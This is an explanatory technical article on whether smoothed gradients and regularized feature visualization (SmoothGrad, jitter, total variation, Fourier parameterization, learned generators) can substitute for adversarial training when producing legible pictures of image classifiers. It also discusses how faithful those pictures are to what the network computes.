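# Can smoothed gradients and regularized feature visualization replace adversarial training? Clear pictures of neural networks and what they show

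## What gradients and feature visualizations show, and why the question arises

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as gazelle, teapot or school bus. Current classifiers are mostly neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled photographs. A network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them what in a photograph produced the score, so researchers try to represent the arithmetic as pictures.

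Input gradients and feature visualization are two common ways to picture what a neural network responds to. On an ordinary classifier, both mostly produce images that look like static. The same calculations produce recognizable images on a classifier that has been through adversarial training, which teaches it to withstand tiny hostile changes to its input. Adding smoothing or other constraints to the calculations can also produce recognizable images from an ordinary classifier, and this takes less computation than adversarial training. Whether these images can replace the ones from an adversarially trained classifier depends on what the constraints do.

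### Input gradients

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $c$ on the image $x$. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The input gradient is the derivative

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

which is one number for each pixel, or three for a colour image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call this a sensitivity map, and the name is a good one: the number at a pixel is the rate at which the score would move if somebody nudged that pixel and left the rest alone.

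The simplest case, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), is a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input, so the gradient describes the whole model. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image and describes the network's behaviour only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero because the score has already levelled off, which is called saturation.

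Showing the gradient as an image requires a rule for turning signed numbers into colours, and the choice of rule affects how clear the image is. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures by using absolute values. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would give negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are balls. They also cap the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have gradients so far above the rest that the uncapped map can look almost entirely black. In the finished image, a bright pixel marks a place where a small change would move the score a lot. In ordinary networks the bright pixels trace the gazelle only roughly, and nothing in the definition of the gradient requires them to trace it at all.

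### Feature visualization

An input gradient belongs to one particular image. Feature visualization is a search for the image to which a chosen part of the network responds most strongly. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation (the output value) of unit $i$ on image $x$, the objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a_i(x).$$

The usual method is gradient ascent on the pixels. Start from random noise or from some photograph, compute the derivative of $a_i$ with respect to every pixel, move every pixel a little in the direction that raises $a_i$, and repeat:

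$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \frac{\partial a_i(x_t)}{\partial x},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is training turned around, with the weights frozen and the pixels changing.

The unit can be a single neuron, a channel (one pattern detector applied at every position in the image) or a class score. For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, prefer the raw score to the probability computed from it, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other classes' scores. They optimize an image rather than search a photograph collection for strong activations because optimization separates what causes an activation from what tends to accompany it. The resulting images still need careful interpretation. A single visualization of one unit in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.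 Several deliberately varied visualizations, checked against real photographs, suggest that it detects fur texture, and a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture also activates it.

However, the procedure mostly fails on an ordinary network when run exactly as written above. The activation rises as it should, but the image fills with fine-grained patterns that don't look like anything. Olah and colleagues note that these patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples.

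### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered very slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong. The standard illustration is an attack on GoogLeNet by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from the loss $L$, the measure of error that training drives down, and computed its gradient with respect to each pixel. Then they threw away everything but the sign and added the result to the photograph at very low strength:

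$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $y$ is the true label. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record, a person cannot see the difference. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture and reports that GoogLeNet's label changes from "panda" to "gibbon". The perturbation keeps only the signs of the input gradient, so the static in the gradient picture also shows how to change the pixels to make the network misclassify the image.

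Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear score $w^\top x$ that has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. Its typical effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so for an image of that size and weights of similar magnitude, the aimed perturbation changes the score nearly 400 times as much. Deep networks are close enough to linear near a typical photograph for the attack to work. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, describes the same contrast in practice, with most networks tolerating a great deal of random noise but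 almost no adversarial noise.

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each training image, the inner maximization finds the change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so trainers approximate the solution with several small gradient steps, bringing the image back within the limit after each one. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The subscript $p$ determines how size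 is measured. With $p=\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$, which allows a larger change at a few pixels.

The budgets are small. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a per-pixel limit of 4/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and 0.005 for a reduced version of ImageNet. Handwritten digits allow a larger limit, 0.3, because they are nearly black and white. A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained on the ordinary loss, without the inner maximization, is called standard. Robustness is a matter of degree. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Adversarial training can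 take up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training, by the estimate of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, and given plenty of training data it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. These drawbacks are the practical reason for wanting a substitute, at least for somebody who only wants the pictures.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often arise because the network has learned patterns that really do predict the label, rather than nonsense. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label. A person picks out a cat by its ears and tail, but the network can also use many other predictive patterns, some of which may be faint textures that no person notices.

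They make this exact for a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. It is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive after an adversary has done the worst that the budget allows,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0,$$

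and non-robust if the adversary can reverse it. A non-robust feature therefore carries real information about the label for as long as nobody tampers with the image.

Tsipras and colleagues show this in a toy model. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and a large number $d$ of weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean offset slightly towards the label, for example by $3/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features the offset is 0.03, so any one of them is almost useless. But averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time, which is better than the strong feature. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse these offsets, and the same classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still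 right 95% of the time under this attack.

The gradients of these two classifiers differ as much as their behaviour does. The averaging classifier's gradient is small and equal across 10,000 inputs and zero on the strong one, while the robust classifier's gradient is nonzero only on the strong input. Each gradient correctly describes its classifier. The distribution is invented, and photographs may not resemble it, but Ilyas and colleagues also found in experiments on real image collections that non-robust features alone were enough to predict labels.

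### The observation, and two ways to a clear picture

Real networks do seem to behave as the toy model suggests. Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed the edges of the object. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difference in feature visualization. With plain gradient ascent, standard networks gave images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image, while robust networks gave recognizable features, and the same ones from different starting images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also reports this difference for a kind of adversarial training that needs less computation and takes a single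 attack step per image.

Someone who wants a clear picture can therefore change the network, by training it adversarially, or keep the standard network and change how the picture is made. The second route includes SmoothGrad (averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image), jitter (shifting the image at random between optimization steps), and various penalties and image models. All of these use a visualization prior, an assumption about how images look that is added when the picture is made. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior too, one that acts on what the network learns. Both routes therefore add an assumption that suits human eyes. Adversarial training puts that assumption in the weights, where it affects every prediction, while a visualization prior leaves the predictions unchanged, which makes it convenient but is also a reason to be suspicious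 of it.

### Legibility and faithfulness

Two terms make the suspicion easier to state. Legibility is how easily a person recognizes something in the picture, and faithfulness is how accurately the picture reflects what the network computes on its ordinary inputs.

A picture of a neural network can be clear without accurately showing what the network does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. They deliberately designed the network to produce this mismatch, so the example doesn't show how often it occurs in networks that haven't been manipulated.

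An image can look meaningless and still accurately describe an ordinary model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, then printed the signs of its weights as an image. The image looks unrelated to 3s or 7s, but it is accurate because a linear model's gradient equals its weights at every input. Shifting each pixel of the test digits by 0.25 against the correct answer, following the pattern in the image, raised the error to 99%, though people can still read the digits. Editing the image until a 3 or a 7 appeared would have made it a less accurate description of the classifier.

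*Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems (not the article of the same name by Olah and colleagues), points out a further problem with feature visualization. Researchers adjust these methods by looking at the output and keeping the changes that make it more intelligible. After enough rounds of this, a method will tend to produce intelligible pictures, so their intelligibility is poor evidence that the network itself is intelligible.

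The noise in a standard network's gradient may not always be meaningful. Smilkov and colleagues allow that it may faithfully describe scattered pixels that matter, but they think it more likely that the derivative fluctuates sharply over distances too small to mean anything. In that case, a local average is the better description. Ilyas and colleagues disagree. They argue that priors imposed on the explanation hide features that standard networks actually use, and they name SmoothGrad as one of the methods that impose such priors. If they are right, a picture that is both faithful and legible requires a different network.

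A prior could also add information that the network doesn't contain, which is worse than hiding information that it does. Suppose a standard network's visualization shows a dog's face after smoothing, jitter and a model of natural images have been applied. The prior may have filtered out other patterns to which the unit responds, in which case the face is accurate but incomplete. Or the unit may respond only to some texture, and the image model has supplied the face around it. Olah and colleagues concede that when an image model is learned from data, it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from that model and which from the network being visualized. The viewer sees the same face in both cases, which raises the question of how much of the information in a clear picture of a standard network comes from the network and how much from the prior.

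## How smoothing, jitter and image priors make a picture clearer

SmoothGrad takes the gradient at many points near a photograph and averages the results. Jitter and smoothness penalties change the quantity that feature visualization maximizes. A Fourier parameterization changes the direction of each step in the search, and a generator network limits the search to images it can produce. None of these methods changes the weights of the network being studied, but each can distort the picture, and several of the distortions follow directly from the formulas.

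### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues showed how sharply the plain gradient can fluctuate. They took a photograph and a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and followed one pixel's derivatives along the straight line between them. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives for that pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely. Such swings are unsurprising in a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it steady.

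A local average evens out these swings. Nobody can compute it exactly in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions, so SmoothGrad estimates it from random samples:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The method adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel, computes the input gradient of the class score on the noisy copy, repeats this $n$ times, and averages the gradients pixel by pixel. The display rules (taking absolute values and capping the largest ones) apply only after averaging, so a pixel's derivatives mostly cancel out if they are positive on some copies and negative on others.

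The noise level $\sigma$ is a fraction of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel value. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10% to 20%, though the best value varies from image to image. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of 25 to 51 brightness levels, which is visible as heavy grain. It is 20 to 40 times the per-pixel limit of 0.005 that Tsipras and colleagues used for adversarial training on ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients over a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which a robust network is trained to be stable.

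They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. The random part of an average over $n$ samples shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 50 samples leave about a seventh of it, and halving what remains would take another 150. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, still uses about 50 samples and 5% to 20% noise.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the settings by eye because they knew of no ground truth for scoring a map. Across 200 randomly chosen images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient, and also more coherent than Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates each pixel's overall contribution to the score. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background, which they could not explain. They allow that the sharpening may have a different cause from the one they propose,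 such as noise affecting some textures more than others. In that case, a clean background in the map would partly reflect the texture of the photograph.

A SmoothGrad map also reflects the network's behaviour on grainy images, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The formula averages the derivatives of the gazelle score over the noisy copies, whether or not the network still recognizes a gazelle in them.

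Some people sharpen a map further by multiplying it by the photograph, but the added sharpness can then come from the photograph rather than the network. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the result even if the gradient has none. Multiplying also removes pixels with the value zero, so if black is zero, a black ball on a white background can never show up, however much the classifier depends on it.

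### Jitter and transformation robustness

Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, trace some of the static in feature visualizations to layers that skip or merge pixels. For example, the first layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, moves its filters across the image four pixels at a time. When the derivative travels back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, in a regular checkerboard pattern. Plain gradient ascent adds this pattern in the same place at every step, so it builds up.

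Jitter moves the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the checkerboard falls in a different place each time and partly evens out. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced the trick at Google in 2015. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wrote it as a change of objective. Without their penalty terms, it amounts to

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_i(\mathrm{jitter}(x;\tau))\big],$$

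where $\tau$ is a random horizontal and vertical shift. The search looks for an image that activates the unit on average over all the shifts. Nobody computes that average directly. Each step draws one shift, computes the gradient for the shifted image and applies the update to the unshifted original. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's picture for AlexNet's "tree frog" class, jitter gave larger and crisper structures.

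Transformation robustness extends the same objective to rotations and changes of size. Olah and colleagues released their code as the Lucid library, and Lucent is a PyTorch version of it. One optimization step applies the transformations shown here from top to bottom.

| Operation | Olah and colleagues | Lucent defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the image | 16 pixels | 12 pixels of mid-grey |
| Shift | up to 16 pixels | up to 8 pixels |
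| Rescale | by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | by 0.90 to 1.10, in steps of 0.02 |
| Rotate | −5° to 5°, whole degrees | −10° to 10°, whole degrees, with 0° more likely |
| Shift again | up to 8 pixels | up to 4 pixels |

Olah and colleagues then crop off the padding, which is there to keep artifacts away from the edges. They run the network on the transformed image, compute the derivative of the activation, carry it back through the rotation, rescaling and shifts to the original image, and update that image. They repeat this 2,560 times for each picture, using Adam, a common optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.05.

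Optimizing a picture to withstand small transformations makes it clearer, but the picture then activates the unit less. The Lucid tutorial prints the activation that the search reaches, which gives a rough idea of the loss. For one GoogLeNet channel, 512 steps without transformations ended at 2,420. With shifts of up to two pixels the value was 1,853, and with padding, two shifts, rescaling by up to about 20% and rotation by up to about 10 degrees it was 1,196. These are single runs, and some of the drop may come from measuring the activation on a transformed image. Even so, shifts of up to two pixels lowered the value by almost a quarter, so much of the activation in the unconstrained picture depended on the exact position of the pixels.

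Longon (2025) ran into this problem in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* while looking for channels in ResNet18, a small image classifier, that respond to a pattern at more than one size. His test required, for example, that the image optimized for a block's input and the image optimized for its main computation activate the block's final output about equally, within a factor of 1.5. Such a test needs images that strongly activate their targets. With high jitter they did so unreliably, so Longon removed jitter from two early blocks, reduced it to 4 pixels in part of the next block and all of the one after, and kept the usual 16 for the rest. He acknowledges that reducing jitter made the pictures less interpretable.

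Longon optimized for the single neuron at the centre of each channel, which probably made the problem worse. A neuron in an early layer responds to only a small patch of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that in AlexNet this patch is 11 pixels wide in the first layer and 163 in the fifth. A shift of 16 pixels can therefore move a pattern outside the patch of a first-layer neuron, but displaces it only slightly for a fifth-layer neuron. Visualizations of a whole channel should suffer less, because a channel applies the same detector at every position. Still, Longon's experience shows that jitter can make a picture clearer while lowering the activation.

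Mahendran and Vedaldi also switched jitter off near the end of a related task, reconstructing a photograph from the network's internal representation of it. Running another 50 steps without jitter, at a tenth of the learning rate, slightly improved the match to the representation without visibly changing the picture. They did not add these steps when maximizing activations.

### Penalties on fine detail

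A more direct way to get rid of static is to subtract a penalty for it from the objective. The best-known penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), an earlier paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi, introduced it for pictures of this kind. Leaving out the constants that set its scale, the penalty is

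$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{u,v}\Big((x_{v,u+1}-x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u}-x_{v,u})^2\Big)^{\beta/2},$$

summed over the colour channels as well, where $u$ and $v$ number the columns and rows.

If a row of 100 pixels alternates between 0 and 1, it has 99 jumps and the penalty is 99. If the row is dark on the left and bright on the right, with one sharp edge, the penalty is 1. The penalty is therefore much larger for static than for an object with a clean outline.

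The exponent $\beta$ determines how sharp the outline stays. With $\beta=1$, a sharp edge from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, and so does a gradual change over four steps of 0.25. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that, with no extra penalty for sudden changes, the optimization concentrated its changes in tiny bright or dark spikes. With $\beta=2$, the sharp edge still adds 1, but the gradual change adds only $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. Blurring the spikes now lowers the penalty, so they disappear, but real edges blur for the same reason. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose $\beta=2$ despite this blur.

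They also penalized extreme pixel values and capped them at twice a typical value. In a network without normalization layers, increasing the contrast of the whole image raises the activations by the same factor, so a search with no limit on pixel values could succeed without finding any pattern.

Blurring the image slightly after each step has nearly the same effect as a penalty. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to pixel-by-pixel alternation, and a Fourier transform gives the strength $\hat{x}_f$ of the wave at each frequency $f$. Blurring multiplies each $\hat{x}_f$ by a factor that is smaller for finer waves. A gradient step on the penalty

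$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f \lambda_f |\hat{x}_f|^2$$

multiplies it by $1-\alpha\lambda_f$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $\lambda_f$ grows with frequency, the two operations are the same, as Olah and colleagues note. A Lucid notebook that recreates their examples combines several of these terms, with a weight of 0.25 on total variation, 1 on blurring and 0.05 on the distance of each pixel from mid-grey.

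Olah and colleagues warn that all such methods discourage real edges along with the noise, because a sharp edge also needs fine waves. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, helps a little. The problem is worst for a unit that responds to fine texture in photographs. The penalty removes the pattern that the picture was supposed to show, and a viewer can't tell from the smooth image that anything is missing.

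### The Fourier parameterization

Olah and colleagues found that they could also suppress static without a penalty, by changing the variables of the search. They store the image as a set of wave strengths and run gradient ascent on those. In symbols, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z),$$

where $z$ holds the numbers that the search adjusts, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, and $s$ is a fixed scale for each frequency. Photographs contain strong coarse waves and weak fine ones, so $s$ is large for coarse waves and small for fine ones.

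The scale matters twice in a step of plain gradient ascent, once when the derivative passes back from the image to $z$ and once when the change in $z$ turns into a change in the image. The wave at frequency $f$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta\hat{x}_f = \alpha\, s_f^2\, \hat{g}_f,$$

where $\hat{g}_f$ is the strength of that wave in the ordinary pixel gradient. If a fine wave has a tenth of the scale of a coarse one, it grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. Adam evens out the step sizes, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

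Colours are treated similarly. The red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured the correlations between them in the training set and chose new colour variables that vary independently. An optimization step then changes overall brightness more readily than it produces colours that are rare in photographs.

The search can still reach every image, and the same images activate the unit most. But the search takes a different route and, since a unit may have many local maxima, may end at a different image. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the new variables only speed up the search or also act as a constraint. Ordinary pixel ascent kept improving for as long as they ran it, which suggests that it was very slowly approaching a similar result. But when they switched off every other constraint, the Fourier version still seemed to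 contain less static.

A comparison in the Lucid tutorial suggests that the search does run faster with decorrelated Fourier variables. After 512 steps on another GoogLeNet channel, the activation had reached 1,191 with these variables and 809 with ordinary pixels. The change of variables thus raised the activation, unlike the transformations. This is again a single pair of runs, and the same learning rate may not suit both versions equally well. The distinction between speed and constraint matters less in practice, because every search stops after a fixed number of steps. If a search stops early, the picture shows the patterns that grow fastest, which under this parameterization are coarse and have natural colours.

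*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) goes further with a method called MACO, which constrains the strengths of the waves themselves.

### Learned generators

Total variation and the Fourier scale express very little about photographs. A generator network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, has learned a great deal more about them. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that takes a code $y$ of 4,096 numbers, and they searched over codes:

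$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(a_i(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. The derivative passes back through the classifier and then through the generator, the weights of both stay fixed, and only the code changes. They also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs, which improved the images a great deal. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes a later version that adds a learned model of realistic codes, plus a little noise at each step for variety.

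The results look close to photographs. To test how much of that came from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled for one classifier, their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for a third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and mostly normal images for the ordinary ones. They also moved the standard views of a school bus, about 2% of that class, into a separate class and retrained the classifier. The picture for the new class showed a whole bus with wheels and windows, which the original class had not produced. So the classifier does affect the picture's layout, colour and sharpness, even when the result differs from what the generator usually produces. But these experiments can't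 show how much of an ordinary picture comes from the classifier, because a unit that responds only to a bird's head and a unit that responds to the whole bird could still give the same image. This generator also drew human and animal faces badly, so a picture without a face is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to faces.

Comparing networks is even harder. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the internal values of one classifier, CaffeNet, and it made the best pictures for that network. Quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet, whose design is less similar, though the greater depth of these networks may also have made the search harder. If this generator were used to compare a standard network with a robust one, a difference in clarity might only reflect which one is more like CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings for image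 quality, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its neuron and how recognizable it was.

### What the methods cost

The number of backward passes, each of which calculates a gradient, is a natural measure of how much computation these methods need. SmoothGrad takes about 50 for each picture. For a feature visualization, Mahendran and Vedaldi used 300 steps, the Lucid tutorial uses 512, and Olah and colleagues used 2,560, with one backward pass per step. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a few seconds for a shallow layer and a few minutes for a deep one on an ordinary processor, and a graphics processor was at least ten times faster. A learned generator must also be trained, which Nguyen and colleagues thought took too much computation to repeat for every network they wanted to visualize.

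Adversarial training needs an extra backward pass for each attack step on each training image. With ten attack steps, each image takes eleven backward passes instead of one. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.3 million images, so each run through it takes about 13 million extra passes, and training requires many runs. Those 13 million passes would be enough for 260,000 SmoothGrad maps or about 5,000 feature visualizations of 2,560 steps. For someone who already has a robust network, however, its plain gradient takes less computation than either method, since it needs only one pass and no noise level or penalty weight.

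Changing a network's weights can also make its gradient maps sharper. Smilkov and colleagues did this by training networks on images with random noise added, which needs no attack steps and so takes about as much compute as ordinary training. The maps became sharper for both handwritten digits and Inception, and they were clearest when SmoothGrad was applied to a network trained with noise. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that a training penalty on large derivatives might work too. Both methods produce a new network, and a clear picture of it may not describe the original.

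## What theory says each method removes

A standard network's gradient can look like static for two reasons. The score may fluctuate between almost identical images, or the network may depend steadily on a pattern so fine that people see it as static. These two causes are hard to tell apart in a real network, but in simple models we can calculate exactly what smoothing, jitter and adversarial training do in each case.

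### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed network

Take the network's score for class $c$ and replace it with its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[S_c(x+\eta)\big].$$

This is the original score convolved with Gaussian noise, so each new value is a weighted average of the old values around it. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, which gives

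$$\nabla_x \bar S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[M_c(x+\eta)\big].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. With enough samples, a SmoothGrad map is therefore the plain input gradient of the smoothed score, not of the original score. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) use the same average with 20 noisy copies and show that the estimate is correct on average for any number of copies.

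They need it for randomized smoothing, a way of making robust classifiers. A randomized-smoothing classifier takes a network's output probabilities, averages them over Gaussian noise, and picks the class with the highest average. The probabilities come from the raw scores through a final step called softmax:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}.$$

SmoothGrad applied to $p_c$ gives the gradient of the randomized-smoothing classifier. It is usually applied to the raw score $S_c$ instead, which gives the gradient of a closely related function.

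The difference matters because the robustness guarantee applies only to the averaged probabilities. If the two highest are $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, no change to the image shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the classifier's answer, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and averaged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this length is 0.53. The theorem holds for any network, including a standard one. But a standard network may be so unsure about noisy images that the guaranteed length is tiny, and Kaur and colleagues mainly use a network trained with noise.

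The same mathematics shows that the gradient of the averaged probability can't be longer than about $0.4/\sigma$, however sharply the original network's output changes. Averaging over noise therefore produces a smoother function, and a SmoothGrad map of the probability accurately describes a classifier with some guaranteed robustness. That classifier is a different function from the standard network, which still makes the predictions.

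Some versions of randomized smoothing count votes instead of averaging probabilities, and SmoothGrad fails for these versions. The network assigns each noisy copy of the input to one class, and this vote stays constant until it jumps to another class. The vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients gives a blank map even though the share of votes varies smoothly.

### A rapid fluctuation disappears

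Suppose the score contains a ripple, $A\sin(k\,u^\top x)$, where $u$ is a direction in the space of images, with length 1. As the image moves along $u$, the score rises and falls by $A$, and $k$ sets how quickly. The ripple's gradient is

$$A\,k\cos(k\,u^\top x)\,u.$$

With $A=0.01$ and $k=100$, the ripple changes the score by at most 0.01 in either direction, but its gradient reaches 1. A steady trend with the same slope would change the score by 1 over one unit of distance. A plain gradient map shows the two equally strongly, although the ripple hardly affects any prediction.

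Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the ripple's gradient by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. For $k=100$ and $\sigma=0.05$ this factor is about 0.000004, which effectively removes the ripple and leaves the trend. A slower ripple with $k=10$ keeps 88% of its gradient at the same noise level. With a finite number of samples, the fast ripple cancels much less completely because each noisy copy falls at a more or less random point on it. An average of 50 copies typically leaves about a tenth of the peak gradient.

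This supports Smilkov and colleagues' explanation of SmoothGrad. If static comes from fluctuations too small to affect the prediction, smoothing removes it and loses almost nothing. But $k$ measures how quickly the score changes between images, not how fine the pattern $u$ looks. The direction $u$ could be a checkerboard or a broad patch of light, and SmoothGrad would treat both the same way.

### A steady pattern stays

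A linear classifier's score is $w^\top x$, so its gradient is $w$ at every image. Every noisy copy of an image therefore gives the same gradient, and SmoothGrad returns the ordinary gradient map. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier on 3s and 7s, and smoothing would not change the unrecognizable picture of its weights.

A row of 224 pixels is enough to compare SmoothGrad with the other methods. Let the row contain two patterns, each scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to the other. Pattern $s$ is one smooth cycle from bright to dark and back, and pattern $h$ alternates between bright and dark at every pixel. There are two equally common classes, and both patterns carry information about them:

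- the amount of $s$ averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with variance 1;
- the amount of $h$ averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with variance $1/30$.

If these amounts are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier weights each pattern by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1 for $s$ and $0.1\times30=3$ for $h$. The pattern $h$ gets the larger weight because it varies much less than $s$, even though it differs less between the classes. The classifier is right about 87% of the time, compared with 84% for $s$ alone and 71% for $h$ alone.

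The model's gradient, $s+3h$, looks mostly like static because the smooth wave $s$ has a height of 0.09, while the alternating pattern $3h$ adds or subtracts 0.20 at every pixel. SmoothGrad correctly returns the same 1:3 ratio of $s$ to $h$.

Suppose the score is averaged over two positions of the row, shifted by 0 and 1 pixel, with the last pixel wrapping around to the front. A one-pixel shift turns $h$ into $-h$, so $h$ cancels completely, while $s$ hardly changes. Random shifts of up to 16 pixels in either direction, as in real jitter, leave on average about 3% of $h$ and 96% of $s$. Gradient ascent then produces an image of a clean wave.

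The Fourier parameterization has a similar effect. Pattern $s$ has frequency 1 and $h$ has frequency 112. If the scale for each frequency is $1/f$, each step of plain gradient ascent applies it twice, which multiplies $s$ relative to $h$ by $112^2$, or 12,544. The corresponding factor for a total variation penalty with $\beta=2$ is about 5,000.

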